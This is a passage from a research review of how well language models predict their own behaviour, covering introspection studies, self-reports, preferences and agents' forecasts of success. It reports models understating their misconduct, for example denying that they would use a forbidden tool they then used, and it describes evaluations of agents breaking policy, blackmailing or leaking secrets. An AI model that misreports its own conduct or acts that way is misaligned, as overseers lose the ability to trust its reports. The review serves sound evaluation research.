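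The second test asked models to predict whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some dangerous. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct only 32% of the time. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting that they would refuse requests they then answered. Their predictions therefore made them seem more cautious than they were.

In the third test, a model ranked four exam questions by how hard it would find them. A question counted as harder if the model got it wrong or needed more tokens to answer it. Larger models ordered about 70% of the question pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%. Models that reason at length before answering did no better at ranking (68.3%) than comparable models that don't (68.7%), although they were better at answering the questions.

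Across the three tests, o4-mini averaged 73%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the 15 models by Ezra and colleagues' estimate, averaged 50%, below the 58% of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. More capable models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.59 between general ability and average score, but ability accounted for only about a third of the variation. Smaller models also lost points for answers in the wrong format, which exaggerates the effect of size.

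Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France and explained that it might choose Berlin, but it answered correctly when given the question. Larger models made the same kind of wrong prediction with harder facts.

### Predicting a word and a conclusion

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports better results from untrained models. In one test from its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, a model must name the k-th word of the answer it would give to an open-ended writing prompt. Scores ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper gives the range of k as 1 to 10 in the main text but 1 to 3 in the appendix. The difference matters because many answers open with the same few words, so always guessing the same word could do fairly well for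 the first word but much less well for the tenth.

A second test is closer to an agent's task because the model must predict the result of its own reasoning. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 ethical dilemmas with two options each and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. Each tested model reasoned through a dilemma in writing ten times, giving a probability for each option each time. The average of these probabilities was the target. The model also had to predict, without reasoning, what it would conclude after reasoning. Finally, it answered the dilemma immediately. This answer is an important baseline because a model whose answer seldom changes after reasoning could predict its conclusion just by answering the question.

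OpenAI's GPT 5.2 beat that baseline, since its predictions were closer to its reasoned conclusions than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues infer that the model has access to its later decision before it reasons. But asking a model to predict the result of careful reasoning might also make it analyze the dilemma more carefully. Their study of another model, Qwen3-32B, fits this explanation. The prediction prompt spread that model's attention over more of the text, which they conjecture produces a broader analysis. GPT 5.2 may therefore have made a better quick judgment of the dilemma without any self-knowledge.

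Naphade and colleagues also had models predict one another. Over four tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them, by a margin that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Binder and colleagues had trained the other models on the target's answers, but Naphade and colleagues did not. Their result shows that a model predicts itself better than other models do without that training, but a model trained on the target's answers might have predicted it equally well.

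### Nine questions and eighteen models

Zeng and colleagues tested 18 models on nine types of question, most about how a change to a prompt would affect the answer. The prompts came from four existing collections covering arithmetic, programming, harmful requests and social bias. The table shows the skill of three open models before any training in self-prediction. A skill of zero means the model did no better than the dummy predictor.

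| Question to the model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this edit change your answer? | −0.11 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| How likely is this edit to change your answer? | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change it? | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Which part of the prompt affects your answer most? | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| How likely is your output to have this feature? | −0.12 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
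| How likely are you to answer correctly? | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| What confidence did you report earlier? | −0.26 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| What will your full output be? | +0.17 | +0.49 | +0.34 |
| Write an edit that would change your answer | +0.49 | +0.57 | +0.57 |
| Average | −0.01 | +0.11 | +0.08 |

Every positive average depends on the last two questions. Without them, the averages are −0.10, −0.01 and −0.03. Both questions require free text, and Zeng and colleagues set the dummy predictor's score to zero for free text, so every partial success counts as skill. A model also needs little self-knowledge to write an edit that changes its answer, because changing a number in an arithmetic problem would change any competent model's answer. The instructions ask for small edits, but the score depends only on whether the answer changes.

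DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average of the 18 models, at 0.147. Stronger models were not consistently better either, and on the first question in the table several frontier models had less skill than smaller ones. Rewording the questions changed the average score by at most 0.02 in a check on six models and five question types. The noise ceiling may have been low for some models, because Zeng and colleagues measured behavior from one sample per prompt for this ranking, and the reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic sample at random even when the experimenter asks for the most likely output.

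One failed prediction involved an arithmetic problem that asks for the combined weight of Grace, who weighs 125 pounds, and Alex, who weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. The answer is 623. Zeng and colleagues added a note that the dataset recorded Alex's weight as 497 pounds, one less than the correct 498. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten samples, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Yet when asked whether the note would change their answer, both models said no, explaining that they would work from the relationship given in the problem.

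Claude Opus 4.7 also answered no and gave the same reason. Its prediction was right, since the note changed its answer in only three of ten samples. Three models made the same prediction, but only Claude Opus 4.7 behaved that way. They seem to have described how a careful solver should treat the note.

Opus 4.7 made similar mistakes on other prompts. One prompt told it to give a smaller number than its calculation suggested. It ignored this instruction in all five samples, but named it as the part of the prompt that most affected its answer. On a programming task, it put the chance of using certain built-in functions at 92% because the standard solution uses one of them, but it used them in only one of five samples. Its forecast followed from what the prompt said in the first case and from what programmers usually do in the second.

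### Does a model have access that others lack?

Privileged access is information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer cannot get. Binder and colleagues took their 17-point advantage for Llama as evidence of it. A commenter on their post about the work, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, offered a simpler explanation. A question might ask for the second letter of the model's answer if it were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. Fine-tuning may teach the model to ignore the "if" and find the second letter of the next country. A model that would answer "Honduras" then answers "o", because the same network produces the country both times, while another model would have produced a different one. On this view, the model only needs to reason in two steps without writing down the first.

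Binder and colleagues replied that this is close to the self-simulation they had proposed and meets their definition of introspection. They also pointed out that untrained models fail at the task, which would be odd if the task were only a rephrased question. Whether or not this counts as introspection, both accounts imply that a model can forecast this way only as far as it can work out its answer internally before writing anything.

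Another objection is that similarity alone could give models an advantage in predicting themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. It concludes that models do predict themselves better, because they can use the abstractions they have learned, but that this does not show awareness of their own processing. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested models without fine-tuning by comparing their stated judgments about sentences with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models' judgments did not track their own probabilities better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

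*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes stronger evidence that models have some kind of access to what drives their choices. Researchers fine-tuned two models to choose between options using random weights for each attribute, then asked them in separate sessions what the weights were. The models' reports correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from models without this training did not (0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models could not have guessed the weights from common sense. However, the fine-tuning may have stored a description of the weights, which the models later recalled without observing how they make choices.

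Binder and colleagues' results show that the type of task explains much of the remaining disagreement. They trained Llama 70B to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and it was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama's 17-point advantage in the main experiment, which used the same models and method, had disappeared. This is probably because many countries could plausibly come after Fiji, so which one a model picks is particular to that model, whereas giving way under pressure is a tendency that another model can learn from examples.

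Later tests of how a change in the prompt affects behavior mostly agree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own and each other's behavior, and found that each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model did. But it notes that a 2026 study by Li and colleagues found privileged access in a test with hints. Zeng and colleagues trained models to estimate how likely an edit was to change an answer, then compared them in pairs. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B better than Llama predicted itself. In another pair, each model predicted itself better than the other model did. Qwen3-8B had a skill of 0.129 on its own behavior, against 0.067 for GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-20B had a skill of 0.125 on its own behavior, against 0.085 for Qwen.

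These later studies used small models, which may have been too weak to show an advantage, since Binder and colleagues had found almost none in GPT-3.5. Lack of ability can't explain why Llama 70B and GPT-4o tied on "Are you sure?", however. Unequal ability can also distort the comparison. Llama-3.1-8B started with much less skill than Qwen3-8B, and a weak forecaster may lose to a strong one even if the weak one has some private information.

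*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead measures how much explanations of a model's behavior help a second model predict that behavior. The first model's own explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, including stronger models. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, showed it too. This is evidence that a model's explanations contain useful information about the model, but it does not show that the model can predict its own behavior unaided.

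The experiments support an own-model advantage for short answers on which models differ arbitrarily, but give little support for one in predicting how an edit or a user's objection will change an answer. An agent in the middle of a task more often has to make the second kind of prediction, because each new tool result is in effect an edit to its prompt.

### From one answer to many actions

A forecast of a single answer has little practical use, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone who wants the answer can run the prompt. A forecast would be more useful for a task that takes hours or changes real files, because running it just to see what happens may be too expensive or risky. But the tests above leave out most of what makes such a task hard to forecast.

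In most single-prompt tests, the model sees the whole prompt that it will later answer. When the invoice agent forecasts at step 3 whether it will edit the configuration, it has not yet seen the test failure that will give it a reason to. It may also write hundreds of words of reasoning before a single action, and self-prediction failed on outputs of similar length, even after training. Zeng and colleagues say their benchmark omits long context, tools, memory and changing user goals, among other things.

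The failure with Grace and Alex could also recur inside a run. The agent might predict that it will take the rounding rule from the company's invoices, then follow a comment in the configuration file that states the wrong rule. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro misjudged the effect of such a note even though they could read it when they made their predictions, and an agent at the start of a run does not yet know which notes it will find.

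## Does a model know how it usually behaves?

Models can describe their own habits fluently, but in the most thorough test so far, these descriptions fitted AI assistants in general about as well as they fitted the model giving them. The descriptions also tended to make the model look better than it was. A model's narrower statements about itself, such as which of two charities it prefers, can predict what it does later if the later task closely resembles the question.

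A model's habits are harder for it to predict than a single answer. For example, a model can't see the hundreds of conversations that would show how often it backs down when a user objects.

### Nine behaviors and twelve models

Blandfort and Pawar compared models' forecasts with their measured behavior on nine evaluations. Five of these need only a short exchange. They measure how much an applicant's demographics affect the model's loan or parole decisions, its exam accuracy in each subject, and how often it abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They also measure how often it picks an exam answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points, and how often it says something it doesn't believe when its instructions push it to.

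The other four evaluations put the model in an agent's position. PropensityBench pressures an agent to use a forbidden tool when a safe one would work. Two have the agent work at an airline's service desk, and record how often it makes a change the airline's policy forbids and how often it transfers the customer to a human. The last places the agent in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die to protect its goal.

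The twelve entries were six small and mid-size models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of these three tested both with and without reasoning. A typical question described a situation and asked how many times out of 100 the model would take a given action. The score was the correlation between the model's answers and the measured rates, and a model that gave the same number every time scored zero.

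Blandfort and Pawar tried fifteen prediction methods. They chose each method's settings on one part of the data, then scored the methods only once on the rest, the frozen test split. They had also written down thirteen expectations in advance, of which nine held, one held partly, and three failed. The table gives average correlations on the test split for nine of the methods.

| Who or what makes the prediction | Correlation |
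|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | +0.04 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| The model, choosing the likelier of two situations | +0.22 |
| The model, about itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
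| The model, about capable AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, given the exact test questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | +0.53 |

A model's description of itself barely correlated (+0.04) with where it was more likely to misbehave. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer in 0% of cases, whatever the exam subject. When shown the exact questions, it made predictions that correlated with its behavior at +0.20. The average behavior of the other models, which can be measured without asking Llama anything, reached +0.37.

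The extra information helped, but the model had no special ability to use it. Claude Sonnet 4 made better predictions from a model's record than the model itself did. Claude Sonnet 4 may simply have been better at interpreting records, so Blandfort and Pawar also had the six smaller models read one another's records. On average, their predictions correlated at +0.24 when they read their own record and at +0.25 when they read another model's.

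Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well as asking about "you". The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, and any advantage for the question about the model itself is at most about 0.03. Blandfort and Pawar also removed "you" from the surrounding text, so that it no longer prompted models to imagine themselves in the situation, and the two questions again did equally well (+0.37 and +0.38, on different data). Each model's answers also matched other models' behavior (+0.25) nearly as well as its own (+0.27).

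The +0.53 in the last row shows how much of a model's behavior the situation explains. It isn't a target for self-forecasts, because getting it requires running the other models on the same test. Once Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the behavior that models share, direct self-reports added no detectable information. Forecasts made with the exact questions added a little (a correlation of +0.12), mostly on demographic bias and on giving way to objections. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, or the models may have noticed something in the questions that the other models' average behavior doesn't reflect.

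Only about 10% of the reliable variation in choosing wrong answers for points was specific to one model, so this behavior, like exam accuracy, left little to know about the individual model. For demographic bias the share was about 76%, which left far more room for self-knowledge to show. But when the models were shown the exact questions, their forecasts about "you" and about agents in general had the same correlation with behavior, +0.26.

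Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that nothing in their training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. They also suggest why single answers are easier. A model computes something like the second letter of "Fuji" in the course of producing the answer, whereas no single computation contains its rate of giving way across all conversations. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by looking inside the models. (They also tried fine-tuning models on their own records, which taught narrow self-predictions but changed the behavior being predicted.)

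### The favorable bias

Asking models about "you" instead of AI agents in general mostly shifted their answers up or down. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, models gave rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for agents in general when working from a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, they rated themselves 7 points higher from a description and 2 points higher with the exact questions. The models therefore shifted their answers in the direction that made them look better, rather than just giving lower numbers for themselves.

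The models' denials were strongest on PropensityBench, where every model flatly denied that it would use the forbidden tool. The measured rates of use averaged 42 points above the models' predictions.

One reason is that "would you" invites a statement of policy. A model that replies "I would not" may be stating a rule it endorses, as a person might, without estimating how often it follows that rule. In a comparison of wordings on the six smaller models, 72% of answers were exactly 0 when the question asked about "you", compared with 49% when it asked about a typical capable AI and was otherwise the same.

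Models gave lower estimates of their own misconduct when the description spelled it out. From a general description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite estimated that it would game the exam 75% of the time on average. When the description explained that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its estimate fell to 0%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's estimate fell from 44% to 8%. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a technique that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions, asking the model only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, not which ones, but the answers provided no usable information.

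Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about agents in general, with the exact test questions shown, as the best-calibrated method. Estimates are 9 points too low on average when the question is about "you", and this method reduces that bias to 2 points because overestimates offset underestimates. The average size of the errors stays about the same, at 24 points compared with 23. Asking about "you" is sometimes more accurate. When models worked from a description of the exam with points, their estimates for themselves were 2 points too low on average, and those for agents in general were 31 points too high.

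Blandfort and Pawar also added the comparison of the two levels after seeing the test results. Its correlations and average bias leave out some truthful denials, such as when a model correctly says it would never blackmail anyone. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in the blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios, in 480 samples at each reasoning setting. A correlation can't be computed when the behavior doesn't vary, so Blandfort and Pawar dropped these cases. They dropped nine of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation for this reason, and six more because the measurements were too noisy.

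### Do stronger models know themselves better?

Blandfort and Pawar did not detect more accurate self-reports from frontier models than from smaller ones. They compared the two groups on four of the short evaluations, because several frontier models behaved too uniformly on the agentic ones. The correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for frontier models, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest gain. Across all twelve entries, those with higher exam scores tended to give somewhat more accurate self-reports (a correlation of +0.48), but with so few entries this could easily be chance.

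Two of the three frontier models made better predictions from the exact questions when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning also improved their predictions about agents in general, so the gain seems to come from interpreting the questions better rather than from predicting their own behavior better in particular. Frontier models' predictions also matched smaller models' behavior about as well as they matched the frontier models' own behavior.

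### Agents judged from the opening scene

The evidence is weakest for the agentic evaluations, where "the exact test questions" meant only the starting state of each run. In the airline customer service evaluation, the agent has a policy of about 1,300 words, and a simulated customer keeps pressing for something the policy forbids, for up to 40 steps. A model predicting how often it would break the policy saw the opening but none of the customer's later arguments, so a poor prediction could reflect a lack of self-knowledge or just the difficulty of foreseeing the conversation.

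Models also differed most from one another on this evaluation. Other models' behavior did not help predict a model's behavior there (correlation −0.09), and neither did forecasts about agents in general (−0.09). Forecasts about "you" did slightly better (+0.11). Self-knowledge would produce this pattern, but a difference of this size is weak evidence because each correlation rests on only seven conditions, and each condition's rate on eight runs.

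An experimenter can also test the model on invented scenarios similar to the real ones. This was the most expensive method, and it scored only +0.14 over all nine evaluations. But on the blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios it was the best predictor, at +0.56, compared with +0.19 for self-report. It did worse (+0.27) when the model writing the scenarios could see the real ones. That model then copied the look of an email inbox but rarely recreated the pressure that led to the harmful choice. When it had only a bare description, its scenarios went straight to the decision.

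### When a stated preference predicts behavior

Other researchers have found close links between what models say and what they do. Many of them start from preferences instead of forecasts. In economics, a stated preference is what a person says they want, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from their choices. If a model says it prefers one charity to another, a researcher can use that preference to predict its behavior, even though the model has not made a prediction itself.

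Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five frontier models to choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible recipients of donations. They then tested in separate queries whether the resulting rankings predicted other behavior. The link weakened as the task moved further from the original question:

- When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the advice matched the model's own ranking almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.
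- When the model divided a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.
- Models refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.
- When a correct answer to a reading question would win money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred. One leaned the other way, and two showed no relationship. The two models' gains were under one percentage point.
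- When success at a task requiring tools would benefit a recipient, preferences made no detectable difference.

The questions behind the first result, "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?", call for much the same judgment. The last result matters most for agents but is also the least certain. Slama and colleagues used 53 research tasks and 16 security challenges, with only the five most and five least preferred recipients for each model, and they warn that they could have missed small effects. An agent trained to be helpful may also do its best regardless of who benefits.

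Even the strong correlations don't show that a model knows anything specific to itself. If all five models favored the same recipients, any one model's ranking would predict another's advice. Blandfort and Pawar criticize earlier work on stated preferences, including this study, for lacking a baseline that predicts a model's behavior without using its stated preferences.

A model can also have consistent preferences that don't predict what it does in other settings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to some of each model's choices between them. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the models' other choices of the same kind, averaged over seven models, but the paper describes a gap between these preferences and what the models did elsewhere. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' questionnaire-style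 answers to predict their moves in the last round of economic games, where there is no later round to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found solid correlations between stated preferences and behavior, but only in certain models.

Researchers can also infer a model's preferences from its decisions, without asking it what it wants. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked models how likely the possible outcomes were and what they would choose, then calculated which preferences over those outcomes would best explain the choices. They used the result to test whether a model pursues its goals consistently.

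### General principles and particular cases

The gap widens when the statement is a broad principle. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions and then put them in concrete situations. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five, but not into two people. On average, the probability of acting on a principle differed from the probability of endorsing it by 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions, so for those it gave no stated principle to compare with its actions.

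These figures probably overstate how badly the models described themselves. Someone can accept one death to save five and still hesitate at two without contradiction. Another question is whether people in general value looks over income in a partner, but the test then casts the model as "Kate", who has to choose between two men. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to casting models as people in this way. She also co-wrote *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the size of the gap depends on how researchers ask the questions, and criticizes the common practice of forcing a choice between two options.

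Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether specific questions predict a model's behavior better than broad ones. One questionnaire asked about attitudes and intentions in the task at hand, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. The other, the Big Five inventory, asks about general traits such as caution. When the model answered the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation, answers to the specific questionnaire correlated with behavior at +0.40 on average over three tasks, similar to what studies of people find. The correlation for the Big Five never exceeded +0.07 on those tasks.

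The specific answers kept their predictive value in a separate conversation only if the behavior was stable. Sycophancy was not stable, and the correlation disappeared. In the card game, the correlation fell from +0.22 to +0.12, both low values. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B were the only models whose answers still clearly predicted behavior overall. Giving models a persona made their descriptions of themselves more consistent between conversations, but the other nine models' answers still did not clearly predict their behavior.

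These correlations also measure something different from what Blandfort and Pawar tested. Kocielnik and colleagues varied a model's settings and instructions and checked whether its behavior changed along with its answers. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model could tell which situations would bring out a behavior, and a model could fail at this even if its behavior and answers changed together.

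In a fourth task, which measured stereotyped associations, behavior was almost perfectly stable between conversations (+0.98), but the more firmly a model said it intended to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its responses were (−0.66 in separate conversations). Some of the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study likewise rated themselves most resistant to pushback on the subjects where they gave way most. Such answers would mislead anyone who took them at face value, though someone with a record of the model's past behavior could learn to read them in reverse.

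### Self-reports in system cards

Some system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks, now include what the model says about itself. Anthropic's (2026) card for Claude Mythos Preview has a chapter on the model's welfare that covers self-reports and preferences between tasks. According to *Section 5*, an outside summary, the model's stated preferences correlated with its internal representations of emotion. Comparing the two checks whether the reports reflect the model's internal state, but not whether they predict what it will do.

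A commentary on the equivalent chapter for Claude Opus 4.7, *opus 4 7 part 3 model welfare*, concludes that the model seems to have learned to give approved answers about itself. The commentary concerns welfare, but the same kind of training could also produce the favorable bias in forecasts of behavior. Interviewing the model again would not reveal this bias, since learned answers can be consistent. To detect it, a developer would have to record what the model says it would do and then measure how often it does it.

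## Can an agent foresee whether it will succeed and what the work will cost?

Agents usually overestimate how often they will succeed and underestimate how many tokens they will need. They mostly overestimate how long the work will take. Asking again partway through a run often doesn't improve their estimates, even though the agent has seen much more by then.

### Forecasts before the first action

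Barkan and colleagues began with 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench collection. They asked models from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama families to estimate their probability of solving each task, and separately had them attempt it. The researchers turned off extended reasoning in the models that had it, because a model could otherwise solve the task first and then report its confidence in a finished answer.

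Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5). The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones and tended to rank tasks better. Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, but several ranked tasks better than most Claude models did.

### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues turned the tasks into a game to test whether experience of failure improves the forecasts. A model received nine contract offers, one at a time. For each, it stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 if its solution worked and lost $1 if it didn't, and it saw the result and its running profit before the next offer. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average,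 and a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

Over 512 such games, GPT-4.1 hardly changed how often it accepted contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of them by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. But it did not get better at telling which tasks it could solve, and its average forecast fell only a little.

The model profited because it had become more selective. Even a weak ability to rank tasks by how likely it is to solve them can raise a model's profit, but only if it declines some of them. Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 tasks, earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, and ranks the tasks only slightly better than chance. If it accepts all 100, it breaks even. If it accepts only the 50 it ranks highest, and 30 of those are solvable, it earns $30 and loses $20, for a profit of $10.

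The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than at the first. All the models stayed overconfident, with average forecasts above 50% in a game where they could solve half the tasks. Given those forecasts, they chose roughly as a cautious decision-maker would have. They lost money mainly because their forecasts were inaccurate, so better forecasts would probably have led to better decisions.

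### Asking again after every tool call

A model learns nothing along the way in a single Python task, so Barkan and colleagues also used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs and feature requests from software projects. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models. Each could make up to 70 tool calls per task and gave a new estimate of its probability of success after each call.

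All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they grew familiar with a task, although the researchers had expected the models' forecasts to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident.

The Sonnet models' confidence rose during a run whether they went on to solve the task or fail it, but it rose faster when they went on to solve it. In an invented example, a model's first forecast is 70% in a run that will succeed and 65% in a run that will fail. Ten tool calls later the forecasts are 90% and 70%, which separates the runs well, but by the fortieth call they are 95% and 93%, and the difference has nearly gone. The Sonnet models' AUROC followed this pattern, rising early in the run and then falling below its starting value. Overconfidence grew because the average forecast kept rising while the success rate stayed the same.

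Most of the OpenAI models ranked tasks better as they worked, with the exception of GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked tasks significantly better after submitting an answer than at the first tool call. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than those that didn't.

Barkan and colleagues did not test why the Sonnet models' confidence rose in failing runs. One likely reason is that failing runs also contain signs of progress. An agent can find a suspicious function, edit it and see its own test script pass without fixing the real fault, and it cannot see the tests that decide the outcome. Several Sonnet models ranked tasks significantly better once they had to reflect on the answer they had submitted, which suggests that they had missed evidence in the history when making their earlier forecasts.

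Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence move in the opposite direction. They used 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes an average of 107 lines across four files. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, read the run at three points and estimated the chance of success. Another agent read the finished patch (the set of code changes).

| Model | Actual success | Forecast at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | From the finished patch |
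|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Kaddour and colleagues call the decline in confidence during a run "cold feet". Confidence fell in 97% of the Claude runs and 71% of the GPT runs. This decline was almost useless as a warning of failure, because both models' forecasts for successful and failed runs stayed within about 5 points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points). By the end, its average forecast was closer to its actual success rate, but it was worse at ranking successful runs above failed ones, with its AUROC falling from 0.62 to 0.52. Gemini was the only one of the three models whose ranking improved, from 0.49 to 0.64.

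The two studies may disagree because Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent during its own run, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh agent to assess unfinished work that wasn't its own. Kaddour and colleagues' prompt also told the agent to consider signs of confusion. The models and tasks differed too, so the results don't show which difference explains the disagreement.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let models declare a task hopeless. They recorded complete runs, then replayed each run to the same model up to each turn and asked whether it could still finish within a fixed budget. The question could not affect the run, which was already complete. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, a simulated warehouse, and SWE-bench.

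In runs that ended in failure, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They mostly recognized that they would fail in the last fifth of the run. Even so, stopping a run the first time the model called the task infeasible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest on the warehouse task and SWE-bench, and close to zero on the search task, where runs ended before the models gave any warning.

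### Reviewing the finished work

Gemini 3 Pro was the most overconfident reviewer in Kaddour and colleagues' study, forecasting a 77% chance of success for patches that worked 22% of the time. Before any work had begun, its average forecast was 99%.

Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of those for successful tasks gave a chance below 30%. Favoritism toward a model's own work does not explain this overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and both were overconfident about every model's patches.

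For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher for forecasts made before the work than for reviews made after it, even though the reviewer had the finished patch and the forecaster had only the task description and the existing code. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant on its own.

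Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts reviewers from how hard the task is. In one case, the task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on knowing the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer gave 82% after reading a tidy-looking patch, but the patch failed. The reviewers also lacked the most useful evidence, because they could read files but not run the code.

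Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, reduced the calibration error of its forecasts from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line patch that added a field to a search, but the patch failed. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after tracing the data further and finding that a later function would drop the field. Looking for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

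The instruction could have helped by making the reviewer more pessimistic about every patch, which improves calibration when most patches fail, or by making it notice actual faults. GPT's results fit the first explanation. Its forecasts fell by 12 points for failed patches and 11 for successful ones, and rescaling the forecasts from its ordinary reviews with a formula fitted to past outcomes worked much better than the instruction (a calibration error of 0.01). Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. These two models seem to have found real faults, although neither model's gap between failed and successful patches is large enough to rule out chance.

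The bug-hunting prompt also made the three models disagree more. Before starting work, all three gave the same verdict on 87% of tasks, counting any forecast above 50% as a prediction of success, but only 13% of those shared verdicts were right. When they hunted for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared verdicts were right. Agreement among several models is therefore poor evidence that a patch works.

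### Research runs that change direction

Confidence in a finished result was far more informative in a study of web research. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models search the web and read pages to answer difficult questions. Each model attempted each question eight times and stated its confidence after every step.

The average AUROC was only about 0.60 halfway through the task, still below 0.70 nine-tenths of the way through, and 0.85 at the last step. Measures calculated from the model's token probabilities did no better at any stage, and neither did programs that combined several measures.

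At the last step, unlike the earlier ones, the agent has an answer it can check against each clue in the question. This may be why these models were so much better at judging their finished work than Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers, who could not run the patch.

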